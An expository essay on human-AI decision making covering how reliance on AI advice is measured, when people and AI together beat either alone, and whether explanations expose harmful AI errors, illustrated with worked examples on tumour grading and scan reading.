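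*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but follows the advice because it still seems the best option. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

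Trust ratings predict reliance only loosely. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow the AI's advice. The scores therefore account for about 18% of the variation in that tendency. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice.

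### Answering before and after the advice

If a surgeon's final grade matches the AI's, the surgeon may have followed the advice or may have reached the same grade alone. To tell these apart, Schemmer and colleagues use a two-step design from research on human advisers. The person answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. The researchers count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice differ, and calculate two ratios:

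relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches to the AI's right answer / all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps a right answer / all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong

Suppose a surgeon grades 100 tumours as high or low in this way:

| First answer | AI's advice | Scans | Final answer right |
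|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Relative AI reliance is 14/20 = 0.70 and relative self-reliance is 6/10 = 0.60. The surgeon ended up agreeing with 9 of the AI's 15 wrong grades, but had already made the same mistake alone in 5 of those cases and switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 4. Without the surgeon's first answers, a researcher would see only the 9 agreements and could overestimate overreliance.

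Researchers need both ratios, just as they need both errors caught and false alarms. Someone who switches at random in 30% of disagreements will score about 0.30 and 0.70. The two ratios add up to about 1 however often someone switches at random, so a sum clearly above 1 suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong. The surgeon in the example has a sum of 1.30.

### Spotting fake hotel reviews

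Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure with 200 people recruited online, one of whom they later excluded. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and earned 12 cents per correct decision on top of a fixed payment. Half of the participants saw only the AI's verdict at the second step. The other half also saw a LIME explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the verdict. The AI was normally about 86% accurate, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them.

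| | Advice only | Advice with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before the advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after the advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in relative AI reliance was barely significant (p = 0.05), and the fall in relative self-reliance was not significant (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that explanations reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the AI more often. They also interpret the first group's high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

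The second conclusion seems doubtful. The first group's ratios add up to 1.01, about what random switching would produce, so these participants may only have been reluctant to change their minds. The sum was 1.08 in the group that saw explanations, but each ratio has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so this 7-point difference would have a standard error of about 6 points if the ratios varied independently. It is therefore unclear whether the explanations improved people's judgment, although accuracy changed more favourably in the group that saw them (p = 0.02).

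The experiment also shows that a trust questionnaire would have been a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Average trust was almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), even though their behaviour differed. Participants who trusted the AI more accepted more of both its right and wrong advice.

In other experiments, explanations moved the two ratios in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based ones, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, and the paper found no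 evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. The overall share can rise simply because people accept more advice and most of it is right.

### Reasonable decisions with bad outcomes

Fok and Weld call the standard behind these ratios outcome-graded reliance, because a decision's grade depends on whether the advice turned out to be right. They object that nobody knows the outcome when they decide. Suppose two loan applications are identical and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay. One repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, the loan officer should have accepted the advice in the first case and rejected it in the second, although the officer had no way to tell them apart when deciding.

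They prefer strategy-graded reliance, which is appropriate when a person accepts advice if the AI can be expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise. Suppose a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and accepts the advice of an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If this is the one case in 100,000 that the AI gets wrong, the person has overrelied by the first standard but decided correctly by the second. Someone who overrules the same AI on a hunch and is right by luck has relied appropriately only by the first standard.

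A good strategy depends on what the person knows. A camera's automatic exposure usually works but can fail in snow, so experienced photographers override it there. A doctor who knows that an AI rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive findings and look more closely at the scans it labels as healthy.

The choice of standard affects how to interpret the ratios. Suppose the 30 scans on which the surgeon and the AI disagreed all looked alike to the surgeon. The AI was right on 20 of them, so the surgeon's best strategy would be to follow it every time. Relative self-reliance would then be 0, which looks like a serious failure even though nobody with the same information could expect to do better.

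Appropriate reliance also does not guarantee good results. Fok and Weld imagine Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, and Blake, who is right 50% of the time. Both use an AI that is right in 10% of cases, and both can always tell when it is right. Their reliance is almost flawless, but Avery gets only 82% of cases right and Blake 55%, because they still have to solve the cases the AI gets wrong themselves.

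Reliance is easier to grade by outcome, because that requires only the answers. To grade a strategy, researchers have to estimate how likely the person and the AI each were to be right, given what the person could see.

### Accepting too often, or on the wrong occasions

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) treat overreliance and underreliance as signs that people cannot tell correct advice from wrong advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate this difficulty from that of accepting advice too often or too rarely overall.

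Their method compares the person with an ideal reasoner, who in this case sees the scan, the person's first answer and the AI's advice, and has to choose one of the two answers. It uses four average payoffs:

- R₀, from always keeping the person's answer or always taking the AI's, whichever is better
- R, from the ideal reasoner's choices
- R_m, from an ideal reasoner who has to accept the AI's advice as often as the person did, but picks the best occasions
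- B, from the person's actual choices

The two losses are then

reliance loss = (R − R_m) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / (R − R₀).

Now suppose the 30 scans do differ in a way the surgeon can see. On 18 sharp scans, the AI is right 16 times and the surgeon twice. On 12 scans blurred by the patient's movement, the AI is right 4 times and the surgeon 8 times. Always following the AI gives 20 correct grades. The ideal reasoner accepts the AI's advice only on the sharp scans, keeps the surgeon's grades on the blurred ones, and gets 16 + 8 = 24 correct.

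The surgeon switched to the AI's grade 18 times, 14 times correctly and 4 times wrongly, and ended up with 20 right grades. A colleague with the same first answers, who accepts everything, also gets 20:

| | Advice accepted | Right grades | Best possible at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 18 of 30 | 20 | 24 | 0% | 100% |
| Colleague | 30 of 30 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0% |

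The surgeon accepts advice at the same rate as the ideal reasoner but on the wrong scans, while the colleague accepts advice too often.

Telling the colleague to be more sceptical would not be enough, because rejecting the advice on 12 scans chosen at random would lower the expected number of right grades from 20 to 16. Reliance loss is what a person could gain by accepting advice at the right rate and also on the right occasions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that steps to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

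An explanation could reduce either loss. If people underestimate the AI, a convincing explanation may make them accept its advice more often, but telling them how often the AI is right would be simpler. Explanations could do more to reduce discrimination loss, because they can vary from case to case, but they have to help people see when the AI is likely to be wrong. A warning that the AI often misgrades blurred scans would help the surgeon, but a heatmap that looks equally convincing on sharp and blurred scans would not. Guo and colleagues therefore suggest that explanations convey how the AI's advice relates to the correct answer, as well as how the AI reached it, which is what LIME and SHAP show.

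Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from three earlier experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people answer LSAT questions with an AI's help. Explanations did not significantly improve performance, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did accept advice somewhat too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss.

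In a hotel review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reasoner would have gained little from the participants' answers. People who saw the AI's accuracy had a lower discrimination loss than people who saw heatmaps, which is puzzling because people cannot tell from an overall accuracy figure which verdicts are wrong. R − R₀ was small, which may matter because dividing by a small number turns minor differences in performance into large differences in loss.

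The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain in all three reanalyses. Guo and colleagues' main estimates compare the person with an ideal reasoner that has in effect memorised the dataset, which makes the person look worse. But they report that their conclusions held when they used clusters of similar cases.

### Making people think before they accept

People must think about an explanation for it to help them accept right advice or reject wrong advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. They tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick judgments at the moment of decision. Checklists and diagnostic time-outs serve this purpose in medicine.

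The analysis covered 199 Mechanical Turk workers, who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals and explained its suggested replacements by their carbohydrate content and flavour. Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, with or without a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs:

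- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- They answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
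| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance and did not differ significantly from one another. But when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because they also rejected some right advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% with the forcing designs.

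The forcing designs are slower and less convenient. A 30-second wait adds 50 minutes to 100 decisions. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64). They also liked them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but neither difference was significant. The evidence that liking conflicts with performance comes mainly from correlations across participants. People who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

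People who enjoy mental effort, as measured by a short questionnaire, gained more from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, the share who found both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient, so the advantage may be limited to harder decisions.

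Researchers also have people answer first so that they can calculate the two reliance ratios, which means the measurement can change the behaviour being measured. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first may have made their participants reluctant to accept advice. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people estimated whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's estimate had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Committing to an answer first may therefore make people less dependent on the AI without helping them recognise its errors.

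HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports similar evidence from medicine. In the study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, people relied more on the AI if they saw explanations before forming their own assessment. Clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. Surgeons who see a suggested grade as soon as they open a scan may therefore accept more errors than a two-step study would indicate.

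### When doctors reject right advice

Forced reflection is meant for people who accept too much advice, but doctors may accept too little. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other doctors and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. Each participant read the same 50 cases in three sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction plus annotations on the scan. Rejecting right advice harmed diagnostic performance more than accepting wrong advice did, and was associated with high uncertainty. The annotations led participants to reject right advice less often and improved their performance, especially on difficult scans that showed bleeding.

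*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives figures from a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* with the same design and number of participants. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Compared with reading scans alone, right advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). A doctor who is right on 80% of scans alone would be right on about 88% with this advice. Reading time fell by 1.8 seconds per scan, which was not significant.

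The odds ratio combines the effects of the advice and the annotations, and it excludes cases in which the AI was wrong. It therefore does not measure how much the annotations add, or their effect when they mark something that is not a bleed. The finding that the annotations reduced underreliance is better evidence of their value.

Underreliance may have done more harm partly because right advice was four times as common as wrong advice. Suppose a doctor reads 50 scans, rejects 15% of the 40 right predictions and accepts 40% of the 10 wrong ones. The doctor makes 6 errors by rejecting right advice and 4 by accepting wrong advice, even though the doctor is much more likely to make an error when the AI is wrong.

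The annotations may have worked because they make a positive finding easier to check. A mark on the scan shows the doctor where to look, much as a highlighted path does in a maze. If the AI finds no bleeding, there is nothing to mark and the doctor still has to search the whole scan. This would explain why the benefit was greatest when there was a bleed.

*Calibrating Reliance* suggests that the problem extends beyond brain scans. In simulations with more than 300 medical professionals and six kinds of diagnosis, including knee scans and heart recordings, participants answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Average accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, and rejecting right advice was more common and more damaging than accepting wrong advice. The design may have contributed to this, because participants had already committed to an answer. This objection applies less to the brain-scan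 study, which held its sessions without AI separately.

A hospital could therefore increase errors by making its doctors wait for the AI's advice. If waiting led the doctor in the example to accept wrong advice in 2 cases instead of 4, but to reject right advice in 10 cases instead of 6 (25% instead of 15%), total errors would rise from 10 to 12.

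## Whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone

A hospital with a network that grades tumours can let its surgeons grade alone, let the network grade alone, or show the surgeons the network's advice. Measures of reliance describe how well surgeons use the advice, but the hospital also needs to know whether this arrangement beats the other two. If it does, the surgeon and the network achieve complementary performance:

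T > max(h, a),

where T is the accuracy of the two together, h is the accuracy of the person alone and a is the accuracy of the AI alone.

Many studies compare the team's performance (T) only with that of the person alone (h). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls an improvement over the person alone "augmentation" and an improvement over both the person and the AI "synergy", which is another name for complementary performance. If a surgeon is right on 80% of scans, the network on 95% and the two together on 90%, the advice has halved the surgeon's errors, but the network alone would have made half as many errors as the team.

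*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone, but the person and AI together never did better than the AI alone. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In another, people guessing whether someone had a high income were right 65% of the time alone and 73% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 75% of the time.

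### Different mistakes, and a way to tell whose answer to take

Suppose the network is right on 85% of scans and the surgeon on 80%. If the surgeon also misjudges every scan the network gets wrong, choosing between their answers cannot give more than 85%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% of scans, so someone who always picked the better answer would be right on 97%. If the surgeon is right on only half of the network's errors, the limit is 92.5%.

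Advice from a network trained on surgeons' past grades may be less useful than its accuracy suggests, because the network may have learned the surgeons' mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists advice with little independent information among the reasons why people and AI together often fall short. It also mentions that people become less vigilant after a run of right answers.

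These limits apply when the surgeon chooses between two finished answers. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that a person and an AI can also exchange information and settle on an answer that neither gave at first. A surgeon who thinks a tumour is grade 2 might look again after the network suggests grade 4, and decide on grade 3. Most experiments give participants little chance to do this, because they offer only two options or show the advice only once.

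### Two theorems about plausible explanations

If a surgeon cannot tell when to follow the network, it doesn't help that the two make different errors. Jin and colleagues prove two theorems about whether people can tell this from how plausible an AI's explanations are. They assume that the probability that a person accepts an answer depends on how plausible its explanation is, and never falls as plausibility rises.

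According to one theorem, if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, the person and the AI together can never outperform the better of the two. The other theorem's condition for complementary performance is that people accept right answers sufficiently more often than wrong ones.

A short calculation shows why, and how much "sufficiently" is. Let r be the share of the AI's right answers that the person accepts and w the share of its wrong answers. Assume that a person who does not accept the advice ignores it and uses their own answer, and that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. Then

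T = a·r + a(1 − r)h + (1 − a)(1 − w)h.

The terms cover cases where the person accepts correct advice, ignores correct advice but reaches the same answer anyway, or ignores wrong advice and answers correctly.

If plausibility is unrelated to correctness, people accept the same share c of right and wrong answers. Setting r = w = c reduces the formula to

T = c·a + (1 − c)·h.

This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it cannot exceed the higher one.

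When r and w differ, the result depends on two quantities. Compared with following the AI every time, ignoring it gains (1 − a)(1 − w)h, from cases where the AI is wrong and the person right, and loses a(1 − r)(1 − h), from cases where the AI is right and the person wrong. If the AI is the better of the two, the pair therefore beats both members when

(1 − w)/(1 − r) > [a/(1 − a)] / [h/(1 − h)].

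For a = 0.85 and h = 0.80, the right-hand side is 5.67/4 = 1.42. The surgeon has to ignore wrong grades at least 1.42 times as often as right ones.

| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Person right on the AI's errors | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 84.75% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | 84.6% |
| 95% | 60% | 80% | 88.95% |
| 95% | 60% | 50% | 87.4% |

In the second row, the surgeon has some ability to recognise wrong advice, but ignores wrong advice only 1.25 times as often as right advice, so the hospital would still do better with the network alone. In the last row, the surgeon's overall accuracy is still 80%, but the surgeon's errors overlap more with the network's. The surgeon spots just as many wrong grades as in the row above, but more often has no better grade to offer.

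When a task has only two possible answers and rejecting the AI's answer means giving the other, the person's own accuracy drops out of the condition for beating the AI, which becomes (1 − w)/(1 − r) > a/(1 − a). In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which fits this case, the AI was right 75% of the time, so people had to reject wrong advice more than 3 times as often as right advice to beat it. With similar photographs, they rejected 63% of wrong and 22% of right advice, a ratio of about 2.9, and narrowly failed to beat the AI.

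Jin and colleagues add a corollary to the second theorem. Because acceptance depends on plausibility, explanations of right answers must be more plausible than explanations of wrong ones. The verifiability score is meant to measure this tendency.

### What the surgeon already knows

People also judge advice by their own knowledge, which the impossibility theorem leaves out. Suppose a surgeon grades 100 scans and is right on 57 of the 60 they feel sure about and 23 of the 40 they feel unsure about, for a total of 80. The network is right on 85% of the scans in each group. If the surgeon keeps their own grade when sure and takes the network's when unsure, they get 57 + 34 = 91 scans right.

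This surgeon accepts 40% of the network's right grades and 40% of its wrong ones, so acceptance is unrelated to whether the network is right. The pair still does better than either alone, even without explanations from the network, because the surgeon asks for help on the scans where they need it. The weighted average above does not apply because it assumes that acceptance is also unrelated to whether the person is right.

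The theorem is therefore best read as a claim about what plausible explanations can contribute, not about what people and AI can achieve together. Explanations could even make a good team perform worse. If convincing heatmaps led the surgeon to accept the network's grade on half of the scans the surgeon felt sure about, the expected total would fall from 91 to 88.

### An experiment with evenly matched partners

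In the eight earlier studies, the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants, which left little room for complementary performance. Bansal and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which the two were about equally accurate. The three tasks were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering LSAT questions. People in pilot tests were right 87%, 85% and 67% of the time, respectively. The researchers then selected 50 beer reviews, 50 book reviews and 20 LSAT questions on which the AI was right 84%, 84% and 65% of the time.

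They recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed about 100 per group after screening. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups saw both of these and an explanation, which took one of three forms:

- reasons for the AI's answer only
- reasons for its two most likely answers
- an "adaptive" explanation, which gave reasons for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it was not

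For the reviews, LIME chose which words to highlight. An additional group saw adaptive explanations made of phrases that one of the researchers had picked, to show what better explanations could achieve. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote all the explanations, using a preparation book.

Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Those who judged reviews earned 5 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents if their accuracy exceeded 90% and a dollar if it exceeded 95%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so participants could not earn a bonus by copying it.

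On all three tasks, every group that worked with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. Seeing the AI's answer and confidence also raised people's accuracy by a relative 2.2% for books and 20.1% for the LSAT, compared with working alone.

No form of explanation did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence alone on any task. People who saw reasons for the AI's answer as well as its confidence judged 88% of the beer reviews correctly. The researchers' own phrases did not do significantly better than LIME's.

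The beer-review results are hard to reconcile with an improvement of even one percentage point from the explanation. With about 100 people per group and standard deviations of 5 and 6 points, the 95% confidence interval for the explanation's effect runs from roughly −2.5 to +0.6 points.

The average combines two opposite effects of explaining the AI's answer. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but, on the beer reviews and the LSAT, less accurate when it was wrong. On the books task, they raised accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. The AI also got few books right that people found hard, which would explain why its advice helped so little on that task.

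The adaptive explanations seemed promising because 7 of the AI's 8 errors in each set of reviews were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. People agreed with the AI less often on these reviews when they saw reasons for both answers. But their overall accuracy did not rise, perhaps because doubting the AI only helps people who can then find the right answer.

People still liked the better explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the researchers' adaptive explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

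The experiment does not show what produced the complementary performance. No group saw the AI's answer without its confidence, so the benefit could have come from the confidence values or from having a second opinion. The conditions were also unusually favourable, with matched accuracy, a reward for outperforming the AI, and immediate feedback, whereas a surgeon may wait months to learn whether a grade was right.

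### A meta-analysis of 106 experiments

To find out how common complementary performance is, Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, and those 74 described 106 experiments.

These experiments yielded 370 effect sizes. One experiment can contribute several. For example, an experiment that tests three displays and scores each in two ways can contribute six. Effect sizes from the same experiment are not independent, because they share participants and a task. The statistical model accounts for this by grouping effect sizes by experiment.

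The measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. For example, if people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, g = −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

Compared with people alone, people with AI performed better, at g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). The comparison with the better of the two was less favourable:

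| Experiments | g against the better of person and AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone made the biggest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for different tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds in pictures, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. The proposed reason is that people who are good at a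 task also know better when to trust themselves. The surgeon who asked for help only when unsure knew when to do so, but someone who guesses at hotel reviews probably does not.

Neither explanations nor confidence values made a significant difference to performance. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may wish to emphasise them less. The finding agrees with the results on beer reviews but is weaker evidence on its own, because it compares experiments that also differ in their tasks, participants and AI. Averaging over all kinds of explanation could also hide a benefit from those that people can check, such as a path through a maze, and harm from those that merely persuade.

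The experiments behind the negative overall result also varied widely. About 98% of the variation in effect sizes came from something other than sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to results in a particular hospital. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall effect disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the pair. Suppose a person and an AI each have a true accuracy of 80%, and an experiment measures each with a standard error of 3 points. The higher of the two measurements will average about 81.7%, so a pair that is equally accurate will look, on average, 1.7 points worse than the better member. This bias is probably too small to explain the large losses where the AI was better, but it could account for part of the modest average loss.

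Publication bias is a less likely explanation. Journals would presumably favour studies in which people and AI succeed together, and tests showed no sign of bias in the comparison with whichever of the two did better alone. The tests did show signs of bias in the comparison with people alone, so the figure of 0.64 may be too high.

### Experiments with generative AI

Most of these experiments used older systems that classify or predict. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies, screen them and extract the data. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

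The results are similar. People with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61) but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without the outlying experiments, the second effect shrinks to −0.20. At least in published experiments, more capable AI has therefore not made it normal for a person and an AI together to do better than either alone.

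Only 171 of the effect sizes, from 54 experiments, include a measurement of the AI working alone. We therefore cannot tell from more than 90% of this evidence whether the person contributed anything, and the experiments that did test the AI alone may not be typical.

The automation adds some uncertainty. An auditing agent from another developer agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include a paper after reading it. It found no wrong numbers in a sample of 30 papers. The researchers also checked 30 papers at each step but regard this as a sanity check. They note that different AI models could make the same mistakes.

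In this newer analysis, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is more favourable to explanations than the 2024 result, but it need not mean that they help people recognise errors. If explanations make people follow the AI more often, and the AI is better than they are, people will do better than they would alone even if the pair never outperforms the AI. The paper reports no corresponding benefit when the pair is compared with whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because experiments with explanations differ from the others in other ways, and because they did not correct for the number of factors they tested.

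Dividing the work between the person and the AI looks more promising. Experiments in which each handled different parts of a task showed better results against people alone (p = 0.005) and against whichever of the two did better alone (p = 0.031), though the same reservations apply. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned the parts in advance, too few for a firm conclusion.

The AI was right on 24 of the 25 beer reviews where it was most confident. If the work were divided so that people judged the other 25 alone, with the same 82% accuracy they had overall, the combined score would be 44.5 out of 50, or 89%. People who had the AI's advice on all 50 did equally well, but they had to judge twice as many reviews. The 89% estimate may be optimistic, because reviews that confuse the AI may also be harder for people.

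This division depends on confidence values that tend to be lower when the AI is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested the same property in an experiment where people made the final choice. The AIs were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This was measured by AUC, which here is the probability that the AI is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Participants were more likely to outperform both the AI and their own unaided answers when AUC was higher. Each 0.1 increase in AUC improved their accuracy, relative to the better of those two, by about 2 percentage points.

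This is some of the best evidence that the right information can produce complementary performance, because accuracy stayed fixed while the quality of the confidence values changed.

*Confirmation bias* describes a test by Liu and colleagues of whether people and AI together do better than the AI alone on unfamiliar cases. They did not in any of three difficult tasks, even though an AI often fails on inputs unlike its training data and people can still use common sense.

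### When beating both may be the wrong standard

Some researchers and developers may object that complementary performance is too high a standard for an AI that is far better than any person. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that people have repeatedly lowered the AI's performance on decision tasks with checkable answers where the AI is already stronger, unless someone designed the collaboration carefully.

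Suppose a network is right on 99% of scans and a surgeon on 80%, with independent errors. By the condition above, the surgeon would have to ignore wrong grades almost 25 times as often as right ones for the pair to do better than the network alone. Say the surgeon ignores 30% of wrong grades and only 2% of right ones, which would be impressive compared with most experiments. In 10,000 scans, the surgeon would correct 24 of the network's 100 errors but introduce about 40 new ones, raising the total to about 116.

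Even if a person and an AI did better together than either alone, the improvement would be hard to detect. Choosing the correct answer every time either of them gave it would raise accuracy only from 99% to 99.8%. Researchers would need about 35,000 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 99% to 99.2%.

One reply is that the comparison is sound but accuracy is the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very harmful errors, and they recommend measures that account for how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the 24 corrected errors were missed tumours, each causing 10 units of harm, and the 40 new ones were false alarms, each causing 1 unit. The surgeon would then prevent 240 units of harm and cause 40, so the pair would do less harm to patients than the network alone, despite making more mistakes.

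A similar objection is that the test doesn't count time saved. Suppose a doctor alone reads 1,000 X-rays with 95% accuracy at 6 minutes each, the AI alone reaches 93%, and the doctor with the AI reaches 95% at 3 minutes each. The pair fails the test because it is no more accurate than the doctor alone, even though it saves 50 hours of work.

The comparison should count those hours for all three arrangements. The AI alone takes none of the doctor's time. Compared with the AI alone, the pair makes 20 fewer errors but takes 3,000 minutes of the doctor's time, or 150 minutes per error avoided. If preventing an error is worth more than 150 minutes of a doctor's time, the pair is the best arrangement overall, and otherwise the AI alone is. A hospital cannot work out which of these applies from a study that reports only the time saved relative to the unaided doctor.

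When an AI is not allowed to decide alone for legal, ethical or safety reasons, Vaccaro and colleagues accept improvement over the unaided person as a suitable standard.

Researchers should still report how the AI performs alone in these cases. In the example with 10,000 scans, requiring a surgeon to make the final choice leads to 16 more errors. A hospital may accept these errors so that somebody is accountable for each decision, but it cannot weigh them against that benefit if nobody has measured them.

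## Safety: whether explanations reveal the failures that matter

For an end user, safety means knowing when the AI is likely to fail and avoiding its most harmful errors. The people in the EUCA interviews who wanted to see how a self-driving car performs at night were asking when it is likely to fail. If a hospital leaves the final grade to a surgeon for safety, the surgeon has to catch the errors that would harm patients. An explanation can raise average accuracy without making anyone safer, because few of the cases being averaged involve serious harm.

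### Edge cases

Jin and colleagues suggest showing users the AI's most dangerous mistakes. In their 2022 paper, they define an edge case as an input xₑ that meets two conditions:

f(xₑ) ≠ ỹ and Risk(xₑ) > r.

Here ỹ is the correct answer, Risk(xₑ) is the harm a wrong answer would do, and r is a threshold. In one of the paper's examples, an AI reports a patient's broken collarbone but misses their broken ribs, an error with severe consequences.

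A global edge case shows how the model behaves in general, while a local one relates to the case at hand. For a surgeon, a local edge case might be a scan that closely resembles the current patient's but where an error would do much more harm.

Developers can fix the criteria in advance or let users set them. Letting users set them seems better, because a developer who wants to sell the system could raise r until hardly any errors qualify. Users will also disagree, since a pianist and a retired teacher would assign different risks to a missed finger fracture.

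Jin and colleagues sketch this method without testing it. It can only show errors that somebody has already found, because checking the first condition requires knowing the correct answer. A short list of edge cases may mean that the model is safe, or that its developer tested it on very few rare diseases. Users would also need to know how many cases of each kind the developer tested.

### Counting harm as well as errors

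Suppose an AI makes 10 errors. Two are severe and cost 50 units of harm each, and eight are mild and cost 1 each. Three explanations help people catch and correct different errors:

| | Severe errors caught (of 2) | Mild errors caught (of 8) | Errors left | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 0 | 6 | 4 | 102 |
| Explanation B | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
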